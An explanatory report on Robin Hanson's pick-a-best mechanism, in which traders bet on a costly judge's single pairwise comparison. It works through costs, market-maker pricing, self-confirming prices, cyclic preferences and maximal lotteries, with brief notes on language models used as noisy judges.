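# Picking the best of many submissions with one costly judge: Hanson's pick-a-best mechanism and its use in AI oversight

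## The problem of many submissions and one expensive judge

The pick-a-best mechanism selects one good item from a large pool of submissions using only one expert comparison. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University known for his work on betting markets, proposed it as a way to get good explanations of market forecasts. People submit candidates for a prize, traders bet on which candidate will win, and a trusted judge compares one pair to settle the bets. The procedure would suit any case where many people can easily propose things, few can evaluate them well, and the buyer needs only one. AI developers now face a version of the same problem. Guan and Du (2026) point out in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* that a language model can easily produce many candidate solutions, but picking the best is often hard.

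### What direct judging costs

Suppose a foundation asks the public to explain a puzzling forecast and receives 256 entries. A specialist charges $500 to compare two entries and name the better one. The obvious way to use her is a knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. Each comparison removes one entry, so finding a winner takes 255 comparisons and costs $127,500. With n entries and a cost of J per comparison, the total is (n − 1)J. According to *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012), this is the cheapest tournament format.

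The specialist is also a noisy pairwise judge, meaning she picks the better of two items more often than not, but not always. If she is right 70% of the time in every match, the best entry survives all eight rounds with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%. The foundation therefore spends $127,500 and very likely picks a worse entry.

A knockout will probably still pick a good submission. Ben-Naim and colleagues modelled a knockout in which the weaker side has a fixed chance of an upset, and derived how the winner's rank depends on the number of entrants. For 256 entrants and a judge that is right 70% of the time, their equation implies that the winner comes from the top 14 or so about half the time. For a buyer who wants a good submission but not necessarily the best, the cost of judging is a bigger problem than the error rate.

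A fixed 70% is also a crude picture of a judge. People rarely confuse an excellent entry with a poor one, and they come close to guessing between two excellent ones. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this in 1927, which the hackathon organiser Athalye, in *Designing a Better Judging System*, applies to competitions. Each time the judge looks at an entry, she perceives its true quality plus a random error drawn from a bell curve, and she picks whichever entry looks better at that moment. If μA and μB are the true qualities, in units where the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1, the probability q that she prefers A to B is

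q = Φ(μA − μB),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A quality gap of 2 gives q = 98%, a gap of 0.5 gives 69%, and a gap of 0.1 gives 54%. A judge of this kind is least reliable in the late rounds, when most of the weak entries have gone. Her mistakes there are also the least costly, because the entries she mixes up are nearly as good as each other.

### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to repeat each comparison. If the specialist judges every match as a best of three, her accuracy per match rises from 70% to 78% and the best entry's chance of winning the knockout rises to 14%, for up to 765 comparisons. A best of nine raises that chance to a little over 43%, but takes up to 2,295 comparisons and costs more than $1.1 million. Repetition gives the least value for money in close matches. *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources* explains that after ν comparisons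 the better entry leads by about νε wins, where ε is the gap between the two entries' chances of winning a comparison, while luck alone produces swings of about √ν. If the judge picks the better entry 55% of the time, ε is 0.1, and the lead outgrows those swings only after about 100 comparisons, which cost $50,000 for one match.

All of this assumes that she errs afresh each time. If the same slick paragraph fools her at every reading, repetition buys nothing.

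Comparing every entry with every other costs even more. A full round-robin needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 256 entries would take 32,640 comparisons and cost $16.3 million. Even that may not identify the best entry. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that roughly the top √n of n competitors remain in contention after one round-robin, which here would be about 16 entries.

Choosing the comparisons more carefully does help. Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying arm among many slot machines in as few pulls as possible. When each pull compares two arms, the problem is called duelling bandits. The method in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) keeps the knockout but repeats matches more often in the later rounds, when there are few pairs left to compare. It is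 designed to find an entry that is nearly the best, meaning one that the true best would beat only slightly more than half the time. Finding the best entry takes more comparisons when the others are close to it. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015), the number of comparisons grows with the sum of the inverse squared gaps between the best entry's score and each of the others', unless the comparisons have some structure to exploit.

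There is a limit to what cleverness can save. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out how many comparisons the best possible strategy needs when the judge errs at a fixed rate e and the buyer tolerates a probability δ of ending up with the wrong entry:

n ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)].

For 256 entries, a 30% error rate and δ = 5%, this comes to about 2,260 comparisons, or $1.13 million. This is a rough estimate, because the formula strictly holds only as δ becomes very small. Their proof also contains a lower bound without that restriction, which implies that any strategy guaranteeing a 5% failure rate needs at least about 1,200 comparisons on average in the worst case. A buyer who insists on the very best entry with this guarantee must therefore expect to pay over $600,000 in the worst case, and the cost grows in proportion to the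 number of entries.

Most organisers therefore turn to cheaper judges. Athalye reports that the average judge at the student hackathon HackMIT saw only 5% of the projects, so the organisers had to combine many partial opinions. Averaging numerical scores works badly in that situation, because a lenient judge may give a 7 to a worse project than one that gets a 4 from a harsh judge. He switched a sister event to pairwise comparisons and fitted Thurstone's model to the results. One division used 235 comparisons to rank 37 teams. At that ratio, 256 entries would need about 1,600 comparisons, which volunteers could manage but which would be far too expensive at $500 each.

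Voting can make up for much of the weakness of individual judges. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a majority that is right about 75% of the time, which beats the specialist. Guan and Du applied voting to AI by running knockouts among eight candidate answers. A panel of language models voted on each match, with each model checking a different aspect, such as logical soundness. Their method came first in 14 of 15 combinations of answer-writing model and task, against alternatives that included a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer). But the gain from voting depends on judges making independent errors, and Guan and Du note that language models used as judges share errors. When most of the panel makes the same mistake, adding members only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

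The other common way to save money is to make a shortlist. Cheap screeners cut 256 entries to 16 and the specialist judges those, which takes 15 comparisons and costs $7,500. Even if the screeners never discard the best entry, it has to win four rounds before a judge who is right 70% of the time, so it wins the contest 24% of the time. The more serious problem is that the foundation hired the specialist because she can see merits that others miss, and the screeners may discard the entries that have them.

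### Predicting a judgement instead of buying it

Hanson complained that many existing systems use low-quality judges often when they could use high-quality judges rarely. He suspected that a market's forecast of what a good judge would say may often be better than a poor judge's direct verdict. In the foundation's case, the many people who can read entries cheaply would bet on what the specialist would prefer instead of voting for their own favourites. The specialist would make one comparison, for $500, mostly to settle the bets. The foundation would also pay a prize, Z, to the winning submitter, and perhaps a subsidy to the traders. Hanson offered this as a conjecture and said he had no theorem to support it.

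The idea rests on prediction markets, which trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if the authorities confirm avian flu in the United States by a certain date. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to profit by buying at 30 cents or selling at 50 cents, and these trades push the price towards what traders believe. Such markets need an outcome that everyone can check afterwards, so a contract can pay out on whether the judge picked an explanation, but not directly on the explanation's quality.

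Why should the price be a probability, though? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive it from a simple model. A cautious trader with wealth w and belief r (in technical terms, one with logarithmic utility) buys

w(r − p) / [p(1 − p)]

contracts at price p, and a negative number means selling. If wealth is unrelated to belief, purchases and sales balance exactly when p equals the average belief. Three equally rich traders who put the chance at 20%, 30% and 70% will trade until the price is 40 cents. If wealth and belief go together, richer traders count for more, which is an advantage if they got rich by being right.

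The economist Charles Manski objected that under other assumptions, the price need not match the average belief. Traders who don't mind risk will stake everything they have, and at 33 cents a dollar buys twice as many contracts as it lets a trader sell. The market then balances at 33 cents when two thirds of traders think the event is less than 33% likely, whatever the average belief is. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the logic but treat it as an extreme case. With ordinary attitudes to risk and moderately spread beliefs, they find gaps between price and average belief of about a percentage point, with the largest near 0 and 1.

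The evidence from real markets is also weakest at extreme prices. Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large online prediction market. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the uncertainty range includes zero. When the researchers grouped related contracts by event and weighted events equally, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Polymarket with its rival Kalshi, reports that the reliability of prices varies by subject in ways that pooled figures hide. A contest with 256 entries has an average price below half a cent, so most of its contracts would be in the range where nobody should read a price as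 a literal probability, though their ordering may still be informative.

Then there is the matter of getting anyone to trade. An ordinary exchange needs a seller for every buyer, and with hundreds of entries and a modest crowd there may be nobody on the other side. A sensible trader should also wonder what a willing counterparty knows. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell, gets around both difficulties. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the version that became standard. If traders hold x_i contracts on outcome i, its price is

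p_i = e^(x_i/b) / Σ_j e^(x_j/b),

so each purchase raises the price of that outcome and lowers the others, and the prices always add up to 1. The number b sets the liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move a price. With two outcomes at 50 cents each and b = $100, a trader who wants to push one price to 60 cents buys about 40.5 contracts for $22.31. She gains $18.23 if she is right about the outcome and loses the $22.31 if she is wrong, which is a good bet for someone who believes in the 60%. With b = $1,000 the same move costs ten times as much.

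The market maker can lose money, and that loss is the subsidy that makes trading worthwhile for people with useful information. If the m outcomes start at equal prices, the operator can lose at most b ln m, however many people trade. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the operator pays for traders' knowledge, to be set by how much the question matters. For 256 entries listed from the start, b = $100 caps the loss at about $555 and b = $1,000 at about $5,545, compared with $127,500 for the knockout. The smaller subsidy also makes prices easier to manipulate, and $555 divided among everyone who reads 256 entries is little pay for the work.

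## The procedure, step by step

Hanson developed his mechanism by asking why prediction markets couldn't explain their estimates, after someone complained that they don't. For example, Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter lost his job at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by a set date. A reader could infer from a price of $40 that Poindexter had about a 40% chance of losing his job, but not why.

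Hanson's first answer was statistical. He had worked on markets built on a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables that records how the probability of each one depends on others. If traders bet on unemployment, interest rates and oil prices together, software could trace a rise in the unemployment forecast back to a rise in the oil price. Hanson suspected that many people would find such an explanation inadequate. *Prediction markets don't reveal the territory* raises a similar complaint, and one reply to it recommends conditional bets, which take effect only if a stated condition holds. According to another reply, such bets make it harder to get enough trading, which may also be a problem for Hanson's markets.

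So Hanson turned to the more general problem of getting one good item of any kind cheaply, with explanations as one case of it.

Hanson published the idea on his blog, Overcoming Bias, between the end of August and 11 November 2017. The blog's *Sitemap* lists it after *An Outside View of AI Control*, which calls Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (published that August) a recent book. The post comes before *Villain Markets* (2017), which another site reposted on 11 November. In *Villain Markets*, Hanson considers a different scarce resource, such as a reporter who can spend a month investigating the finances of only one member of Congress, and invites the public to advise on where to send her.

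### What the organiser needs

Hanson lists five requirements:

1. A prize, Z, for whoever submits the winning item.
2. A community of people willing to submit candidates and to post a bond, B, with each one.
3. An expensive but trustworthy judge, who charges J and tends to pick the better of two candidates, though with errors.
4. A community of people who think they can guess how the judge will rate candidates on average, some of whom are right.
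5. A way of deciding whether one candidate is too derivative of another, which costs B and makes few mistakes.

The fourth requires only some of the traders to be right. Without a subsidy, trading moves money from one trader to another, so those who predict the judge's verdicts poorly lose money to those who predict them well.

The fifth is there because every candidate is public. Traders need to read the candidates to bet sensibly, but publishing them also lets anyone copy the leading one, change a few words and compete for the same prize.

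### From submission to payout

Anyone may submit one or more candidates before the deadline, with a bond for each. The organiser publishes each candidate when it arrives. The order of arrival matters because only people who submitted before the winner can accuse the winner of copying.

Trading starts while candidates are still coming in. For every candidate c there is a contract that pays $1 if c wins, with price p_c. There is one more contract, which pays $1 if the winner is not yet submitted, with price p_Y. Exactly one of these contracts will pay out, so the prices have to satisfy

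1 = p_Y + Σ_c p_c.

Without the extra contract, a lone first candidate would have to trade at $1, even if everyone expected a better one the next day.

Hanson says only that the organiser will "somehow" define prices that add up in this way. This is harder when a new candidate arrives. Suppose A is alone on the list at 55 cents, which leaves 45 cents for "not yet submitted". When B arrives, the organiser could swap each "not yet submitted" contract for two contracts, one on B and one on anything that comes after B. Together they pay in exactly the cases where the old contract would have paid. If B opens at 25 cents, the contract on later arrivals is worth 20 cents, and nobody loses money in the swap.

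Submissions close at the deadline, and Hanson recommends taking the candidate with the highest price. The buyer receives this item before the rest of the procedure begins.

Trading continues through a final window, such as one day, and the organiser reads the prices at a random moment in that window. Nobody knows the moment in advance, so briefly pushing up a price is harder to profit from. "Not yet submitted" ought to be worthless by now, since nothing more can arrive. If it isn't, Hanson would rescale the other prices. For example, if three candidates are at 38, 38 and 19 cents and "not yet submitted" is at 5 cents, dividing the candidates' prices by 0.95 gives 40, 40 and 20 cents.

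The organiser then draws two candidates at random, each with a probability equal to its price. The draws are with replacement, so the same candidate can be drawn twice. Hanson worried that showing the judge the two highest-priced candidates, though simpler, would give people more reason to manipulate the prices.

The judge compares the pair and picks a tentative winner. For a limited time, anyone who submitted an earlier candidate can bring a derivative challenge, claiming that the tentative winner copies too much from their own entry. The organiser spends B on investigating the claim. If it fails, the challenger forfeits their bond and the tentative winner stays in place. If it succeeds, the tentative winner's submitter forfeits their bond and the challenger's entry becomes the tentative winner. Honest entrants are safe from speculative challenges only if potential challengers expect the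 chance of a mistaken ruling to be less than B/Z.

When all the challenges are over, the tentative winner becomes the official winner. Its submitter receives Z, and each contract on it pays $1.

### A run with three candidates

Suppose the foundation offers a prize of $10,000, the specialist charges $500 for a comparison, and each submission needs a bond of $200. Three candidates arrive in the order A, B, C. At the deadline they trade at 40, 40 and 20 cents, and the prices stay there through the final day. Hanson gives no rule for breaking the tie between A and B, so the foundation tosses a coin and takes A.

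The two draws can then produce six results:

| Result of the draws | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 0.40 × 0.40 | 32% |
| A and C | 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 | 16% |
| B and C | 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 | 16% |
| A twice | 0.40 × 0.40 | 16% |
| B twice | 0.40 × 0.40 | 16% |
| C twice | 0.20 × 0.20 | 4% |

The mixed pairs have a factor of 2 because either candidate can come up first.

In 36% of runs, both draws produce the same candidate. Hanson does not say what happens then. The specialist can't compare a candidate with itself, so presumably that candidate becomes the tentative winner without any judgement. The foundation would pay the specialist $500 only in the other 64% of runs, an average of $320 per run.

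The chance of drawing the same candidate twice is the sum of the squared prices. It is 0.4% with 256 equally priced candidates and 82% with one candidate at 90 cents and a single rival at 10 cents. On this reading, the judge is rarely used when traders strongly agree, which saves money but also means that a favourite wins mostly because of its own price.

An organiser could instead keep drawing until the two candidates differ. The pair A and B would then come up 50% of the time, and each pair with C 25% of the time. The specialist would always have two different candidates to compare, and C would reach her in half of all runs instead of 32%. Because the choice of rule changes C's odds, an organiser would have to announce it before trading starts.

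Suppose the draws produce A and C, and the specialist prefers C. C is now the tentative winner, even though it had the lowest price of the three. The submitter of A thinks that C borrowed A's central argument and brings a challenge. Leaving the traders aside, the money then moves as follows:

| | Challenge fails | Challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | −$10,500 | −$10,500 |
| Submitter of A | −$200 | +$10,000 |
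| Submitter of B | $0 | $0 |
| Submitter of C | +$10,000 | −$200 |
| Specialist | +$500 | +$500 |
| Whoever checks for copying | +$200 | +$200 |

The table assumes that submitters who lose no challenge get their bonds back, which Hanson implies but does not state.

A trader who bought 100 contracts on C at 20 cents paid $20. She collects $100 if the challenge fails and nothing if it succeeds, because the contracts pay on the official winner, not the specialist's choice. Traders therefore have to predict both the specialist's choice and the ruling on copying.

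B's submitter could also have challenged, since B came in before C. A successful challenge would have won $10,000 for a candidate that the specialist never saw. Such challenges must eventually end, because each success puts an earlier candidate in the lead and A came first.

### Why the judge still has to judge

If the challenge fails, the foundation has A and has paid $10,000 to the person who wrote C. This is not unusual. If 40 cents is an accurate probability, the foundation's choice wins the prize only 40% of the time. In more than a third of runs, the draws never produce A.

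If the traders know what they are doing, the deadline price is a better guide for the foundation than the official winner, and it is available sooner. It reflects what traders expect from every possible draw and verdict. The official winner depends on just two random draws and one comparison by a judge who makes mistakes. At these prices C would win 20% of the time, sometimes only because the draw picked it twice. Since the candidates are all public, the foundation could still switch to C if C won, but it would be giving a lot of weight to one comparison.

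If the foundation chose A at the deadline without asking the specialist, the contracts would need some other way to pay out. Paying on whichever candidate had the highest price would leave traders predicting one another, and a candidate could win just because enough people expected it to. A verdict from outside the market gives them something else to predict. A trader who thinks the others have misjudged what the specialist will decide can buy the underpriced candidate and profit if right, even if the others never change their minds.

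The foundation could also promise a judgement and then skip it, which would save $10,500. It could probably do this only once, because submitters who expected no prize would not write anything and traders who expected no verdict would have no reason to study the specialist's preferences. An organiser without a reputation to lose might have to hand the money to a third party before the contest opens.

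### Who pays

Hanson says a buyer can get a pretty good thing for Z + J. In the example that is $10,500, and it would be the same with 256 entries, because the number of comparisons does not depend on the number of entries. A knockout tournament with 256 entries would cost $137,500, including the same prize.

The foundation pays nothing for copying checks, because the loser of each challenge forfeits a bond that covers the cost. Most submitters get nothing for their work, and all of them have to leave a $200 bond until the challenge window closes. With 256 entries, the bonds total $51,200. The requirement may put off a good writer who can't spare the money.

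The sum Z + J leaves out any subsidy to the market. With three candidates listed from the start and b = $100, Hanson's standard market maker can lose at most about $110. But in this procedure candidates arrive one at a time, so the limit depends on how the organiser prices newcomers. Suppose each new candidate opens at half the price remaining on "not yet submitted". By the market maker's formula, each arrival then adds b ln 2, or about $69, to the possible loss. After 256 entries the limit would be about $17,700, compared with $555 if all 256 had been listed at equal prices from the start. The organiser can keep the limit near the lower figure by estimating how many entries will come and opening each at a suitably low price. The pricing of newcomers, which Hanson's description leaves at "somehow", could therefore affect the budget more than the judge's fee does.

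Z + J also leaves out the traders' time. At ten minutes per entry, reading 256 entries once takes almost 43 hours. Traders can divide up the reading, and many would read only the entries that interest them, but someone still has to notice a good entry even if it arrives late and has a dull title.

### Variants

Hanson thought the process was easy to generalise. The organiser could subsidise the market, use several judges, or ask each judge to rank more than two candidates. With three draws in the running example, the chance of getting the same candidate every time is 13.6%, compared with 36% for two draws, so the judge would usually have different candidates to compare.

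The chance of drawing a candidate need not be proportional to its price either. If the organiser squares the prices before rescaling them, A and B each have a 44% chance on every draw, and C has 11%. The chance that C comes up at least once falls from 36% to 21%. This reserves more of the judge's attention for the favourites, but anyone who can push up a price also gains more by doing so. Hanson also suggests averaging the prices over a period, so that a brief jump would count for little.

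His other two variants concern copying. One adds markets on whether a given challenge would succeed, and the other lets people withdraw a submission before anyone formally challenges it. The two work well together. For example, if traders put the chance of a successful challenge to C at 90%, C's submitter could withdraw and save the $200 bond. An honest submitter facing a baseless accusation could point to a market estimate of 2%.

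Hanson had no theorem showing that this procedure works well, but he was fairly sure it does. The step most in need of a proof is his advice to take the highest-priced candidate. A contract on A pays if A gets through the draws, the comparison and any challenges, whether or not A is the best explanation, and A's chance in the draws depends on the contract's own price.

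## What the market prices settle at

Hanson didn't work out where prices would settle when they also determine the draws, so the derivation here is this report's own. It assumes that traders are risk-neutral (they care only about the average payout) and know how often the judge would prefer each candidate to each of the others. It also assumes that nobody brings a challenge, and that a candidate wins without a judgement if it is drawn both times.

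### The chance of winning

Candidate c can win in two ways. Both draws may produce c, which has probability p_c². Or one draw produces c and the other produces a rival j, which has probability 2p_c p_j, and the judge then prefers c with probability q_cj. The total chance of winning is

W_c = p_c² + 2p_c Σ_(j≠c) q_cj p_j.

If q is set to 1/2 for a candidate against itself, the first term fits into the sum:

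W_c = 2p_c Q_c, where Q_c = Σ_j q_cj p_j.

Q_c is the average of c's preference probabilities, weighted by price. A contract is underpriced when Q_c is above 1/2 and overpriced when it is below 1/2.

Two earlier papers in voting theory, neither of them about markets, derive the same formula. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (Laslier and Laslier, 2013) derives it for a judge who never errs, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) derives it for a group of voters who disagree.

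In the foundation's contest, A, B and C stood at 40, 40 and 20 cents. Suppose the specialist prefers A to B 70% of the time, A to C 90% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Then

- W_A = 2 × 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.528
- W_B = 2 × 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.368
- W_C = 2 × 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.104

A contract on A costs 40 cents and is worth 52.8 cents, so traders should buy it. But if they push its price up to 52.8 cents, A is drawn more often and the contract's value rises again. The table shows the calculation repeated, using the winning chances from each step as the prices for the next.

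| Step | A | B | C | Chance that the draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0¢ | 40.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 64% |
| 1 | 52.8¢ | 36.8¢ | 10.4¢ | 57% |
| 2 | 65.0¢ | 30.6¢ | 4.5¢ | 48% |
| 3 | 75.2¢ | 23.2¢ | 1.6¢ | 38% |
| 5 | 88.9¢ | 10.9¢ | 0.1¢ | 20% |
| 7 | 95.6¢ | 4.4¢ | 0.0¢ | 8% |

Real traders wouldn't move in these steps, and someone who saw where the price was heading would buy A at once. The price rises either way, because the judge prefers A to each rival more than half the time. Q_A is therefore above 1/2 at every price between zero and $1, and A stays underpriced until it reaches $1.

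This provides some of the missing support for Hanson's advice to take the highest-priced candidate. If one candidate beats every other more often than not, traders can always expect to profit by buying it.

### Favourites that confirm their own price

The prices can settle with A at $1, but they can also settle with any other candidate at $1, however bad. If C traded at $1, for example, both draws would produce C, so C would win automatically and its price would be correct.

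Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence their own outcomes. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it. A price of $1 for C is a fixed point, so a price can be a perfectly accurate forecast and still be useless for choosing a candidate.

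What matters is whether a bad favourite would survive a small trade against it. Suppose C is at 99 cents and A is at 1 cent. A has two chances to come up, so it reaches the judge in about 2% of runs, and it beats C in 90% of those. Its chance of winning is therefore about 1.8%, and a contract that costs 1 cent is worth about 1.8 cents. The expected return on the stake is 80%. In general, a cheap rival that beats the favourite with probability q returns

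2q − 1.

If other traders then buy A too, its chances improve further. C at $1 is like a pencil standing on its point.

The push is much weaker when the favourite is only slightly worse than its rival. Betting on a rival that would beat it 55% of the time returns 10%. If traders ignore contracts that return less than 20%, the favourite's price can stay near $1 even when a rival would beat it up to 60% of the time.

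Cautious traders stake even less. In the formula Wolfers and Zitzewitz use for such traders, someone with wealth w who is choosing between two candidates and expects prices to stay the same buys w(2q − 1) contracts on the better one, where q is the probability that it wins a comparison. With $10,000 and a price of 1 cent, she spends $80 if the better candidate wins 90% of comparisons and $10 if it wins 55%. She may reasonably decide that a $10 bet is not worth the time it takes to read two long explanations.

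A noisy judge makes these problems worse by lowering the expected return on backing a better entry. In Thurstone's model, a quality gap that gives the better entry a 70% chance of winning the comparison gives a 40% expected return to a trader who buys it as a cheap rival. If the judge's errors were twice as large, the same gap would give a 60% chance and a return of about 21%. Traders who can see that the favourite is poor have little reason to trade on that unless they expect the judge to see it too.

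### How to read the prices

A's price in the last row of the table is almost 96 cents, although the specialist would still prefer B in 30% of direct comparisons. A's price would also approach $1, but more slowly, if A beat every rival only 51% of the time. A high price here therefore means, at most, that traders expect the judge to prefer that candidate more often than not. It is not the probability that the candidate is the best one, and it is a very poor guide to the margin.

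If the judge is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, Q is 1/2 for both at any prices, so the prices can settle anywhere, such as 50 and 50 cents or 90 and 10. Prices are almost as unconstrained in a near-tie, because correcting them returns only a few per cent. The buyer loses little from this if the two items are about equally good, but could lose a lot if they differ in ways the judge can't detect.

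As the last column of the table shows, the specialist has less to do as the favourite's price rises. Traders still have an incentive to correct a bad favourite, because a rival's contract gets cheaper as fast as its comparisons get rarer. But at 1 cent, that contract rarely pays anything, though when it does it pays a hundred times the stake. The buyer also rarely gets a verdict that could show whether the traders were right.

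An organiser can avoid this by drawing again until the two candidates differ. With two candidates, each price then settles at the chance that the judge prefers that candidate. In the foundation's contest, A would settle at 70 cents, B at 30 cents and C at zero. Under this rule, a high price does not protect a bad candidate. If C were at 99 cents and A at 1 cent, with no other candidates, A's contract would be worth 90 cents.

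The drawback is that a candidate can now gain from facing weak opponents. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Under this rule B settles at 48.9 cents and A at 48.6 cents, so the foundation would take B even though A beats every rival more often than not. The mistake is small here because A and B are nearly tied, but the argument for choosing the highest-priced candidate no longer holds in every case.

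### When the judge's preferences go round in a circle

So far one entry has always beaten all the others, but such an entry may not exist. A judge might compare entries on accuracy, clarity and originality, and pick whichever is better on two of the three. Then A could beat B on accuracy and clarity, B could beat C on accuracy and originality, and C could beat A on clarity and originality. Thurstone's judge can't produce a cycle like this, because each entry has a single level of quality and the better one is always more likely to win.

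*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people sometimes have circular preferences. In its tests of AI judges, GPT-4o produced fewer cycles than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the models to reason before ranking a pair made their verdicts more accurate but also produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the problem as significant even for advanced models such as GPT-4, and reports that an earlier attempt to fix it with six prompts helped only a little.

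If A, B and C form a cycle, no favourite's price can stay at $1, because some rival beats it and is a bargain at a low price. There is still a set of prices at which nobody can profit. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, proposed choosing between options by a lottery that voters like at least as much as any other, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. Here, a maximal lottery is a set of prices at which no candidate's Q is above 1/2, so no contract is a bargain, however low its price.

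When one candidate beats every other, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so C's price cannot settle at $1 in the foundation's contest. When three candidates beat one another in a circle, each by the same margin, the lottery gives each a probability of 1/3.

When the margins in a cycle are unequal, the option with the highest price can lose to one with a much lower price. One of Brandl and Brandt's examples has 900 voters and four options. 75% of voters prefer option 1 to option 2, 67% prefer 2 to 3, and 58% prefer 3 to 1, while option 4 loses to all of them. The maximal lottery gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0. If a judge had these preferences, a buyer who followed Hanson's advice would take option 3 at 50 cents, but the judge would prefer option 2 to option 3 in two comparisons out of three. Option 2 is priced at only about 17 cents because it loses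 so heavily to option 1. The highest price is therefore a weaker reason to choose an option when there is a cycle, though every other option also loses to at least one rival.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries are the only method that meets two consistency requirements, one for merging separate groups of voters and one for groups of similar options. Under maximal lotteries, near-copies of an option share its probability and don't change the other options' chances. This is useful in an open contest, but picking the option with the highest price doesn't preserve it. If A, B and C are at 33 cents each and somebody submits a near-copy of A, the two versions of A may fall to 17 cents each while B and C stay at 33, so neither version of A would be picked.

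### Would trading get there?

Prices at which nobody can profit are of little use if trading never reaches them. Brandl and Brandt describe a process that gets close, using almost the same step as Hanson's. An urn contains balls labelled with the options. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and picks the option she prefers, which becomes the decision for that round. She relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both back. Occasionally, someone draws a ball and gives it a random label. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn is large enough and random relabelling is rare enough, the mix of balls stays close to a maximal lottery in most rounds.

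The urn is updated using actual verdicts, while Hanson's traders have to predict them. In one simulation with 50 balls and three options, the option that beat the others held at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By round 177, 160 voters had compared a pair of options, which would cost $80,000 at the specialist's rate.

Without the random labels, every option but one eventually vanishes from the urn, and the survivor need not be a good one. In a version with an unlimited number of balls, the mix can circle the maximal lottery forever. Laslier and Laslier studied an urn where each winner gains an extra ball. They found that drawing two options at a time can also produce endless cycling, but drawing three always leads to the maximal lottery. Their result assumes a judge who never errs and concerns an urn rather than traders, but it gives some support to Hanson's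 suggestion that judges could rank more than two candidates.

Hanson's market has no equivalent of the random labels. An organiser could add one by ignoring the prices in a small share of draws, say 10%, and picking a candidate uniformly at random instead. The condition that every price equals its candidate's winning chance then has the same form as an equation in Brandl and Brandt's paper. They prove that this equation has exactly one solution, which approaches a maximal lottery as the random share shrinks. They also prove that a process that keeps adjusting in the direction of the error reaches this solution from any starting point.

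With 10% of draws made this way, the foundation's contest settles at about 93 cents for A, 6 cents for B and 1 cent for C. A price of $1 for C is no longer self-confirming, because a contract on C would then be worth only 90 cents. The judge sees two different candidates in about 23% of runs. Prices also start to reflect the size of a lead. In a two-candidate contest, the stronger candidate's price settles at 55 cents if it wins 51% of comparisons and at 92 cents if it wins 70%. This removes the worst of the self-confirming prices, and it would be a small change to Hanson's design, since he allowed for drawing chances that aren't proportional to prices.

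### Why not show the judge the top two?

One reader of Hanson's post suggested showing the judge the two highest-priced candidates. This would invite manipulation and also make the best candidate harder to find.

Suppose C is at 45 cents, B is at 40 cents and A is at 15 cents, perhaps because A came in late. With random draws, A has a 22.8% chance of winning, so traders have a reason to buy its contract, which has an expected return of 52%. If the judge sees only the two submissions with the highest prices, B wins 70% of the time and C wins 30% of the time. A can't win unless its price overtakes B's, so holders who expect it to stay in third place have a reason to sell, which pushes its price down further. The prices settle at 70 cents for B and 30 cents for C, and the foundation takes B, although the specialist would prefer A to either.

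Elections with a run-off between two candidates have the same weakness. In the 2007 French presidential election, François Bayrou came third in the first round and missed the run-off, although polls suggested he would have beaten either finalist head to head.

A trader with enough money could get A to the judge. Suppose B is at 69 cents, C at 30 cents and A at 1 cent, and the organiser uses Hanson's standard market maker with b = $1,000. Raising A's price to match C's takes about 3,400 contracts, which cost $255. Buying slightly more sends A to the judge, where it beats B 70% of the time, so the contracts pay nearly $2,400 on average. But a trader who knows just as much and has only $100 leaves A in third place and loses the money, unless others also buy A. With random draws, even a $1 purchase has a positive expected return, so traders can correct the price a little at a time.

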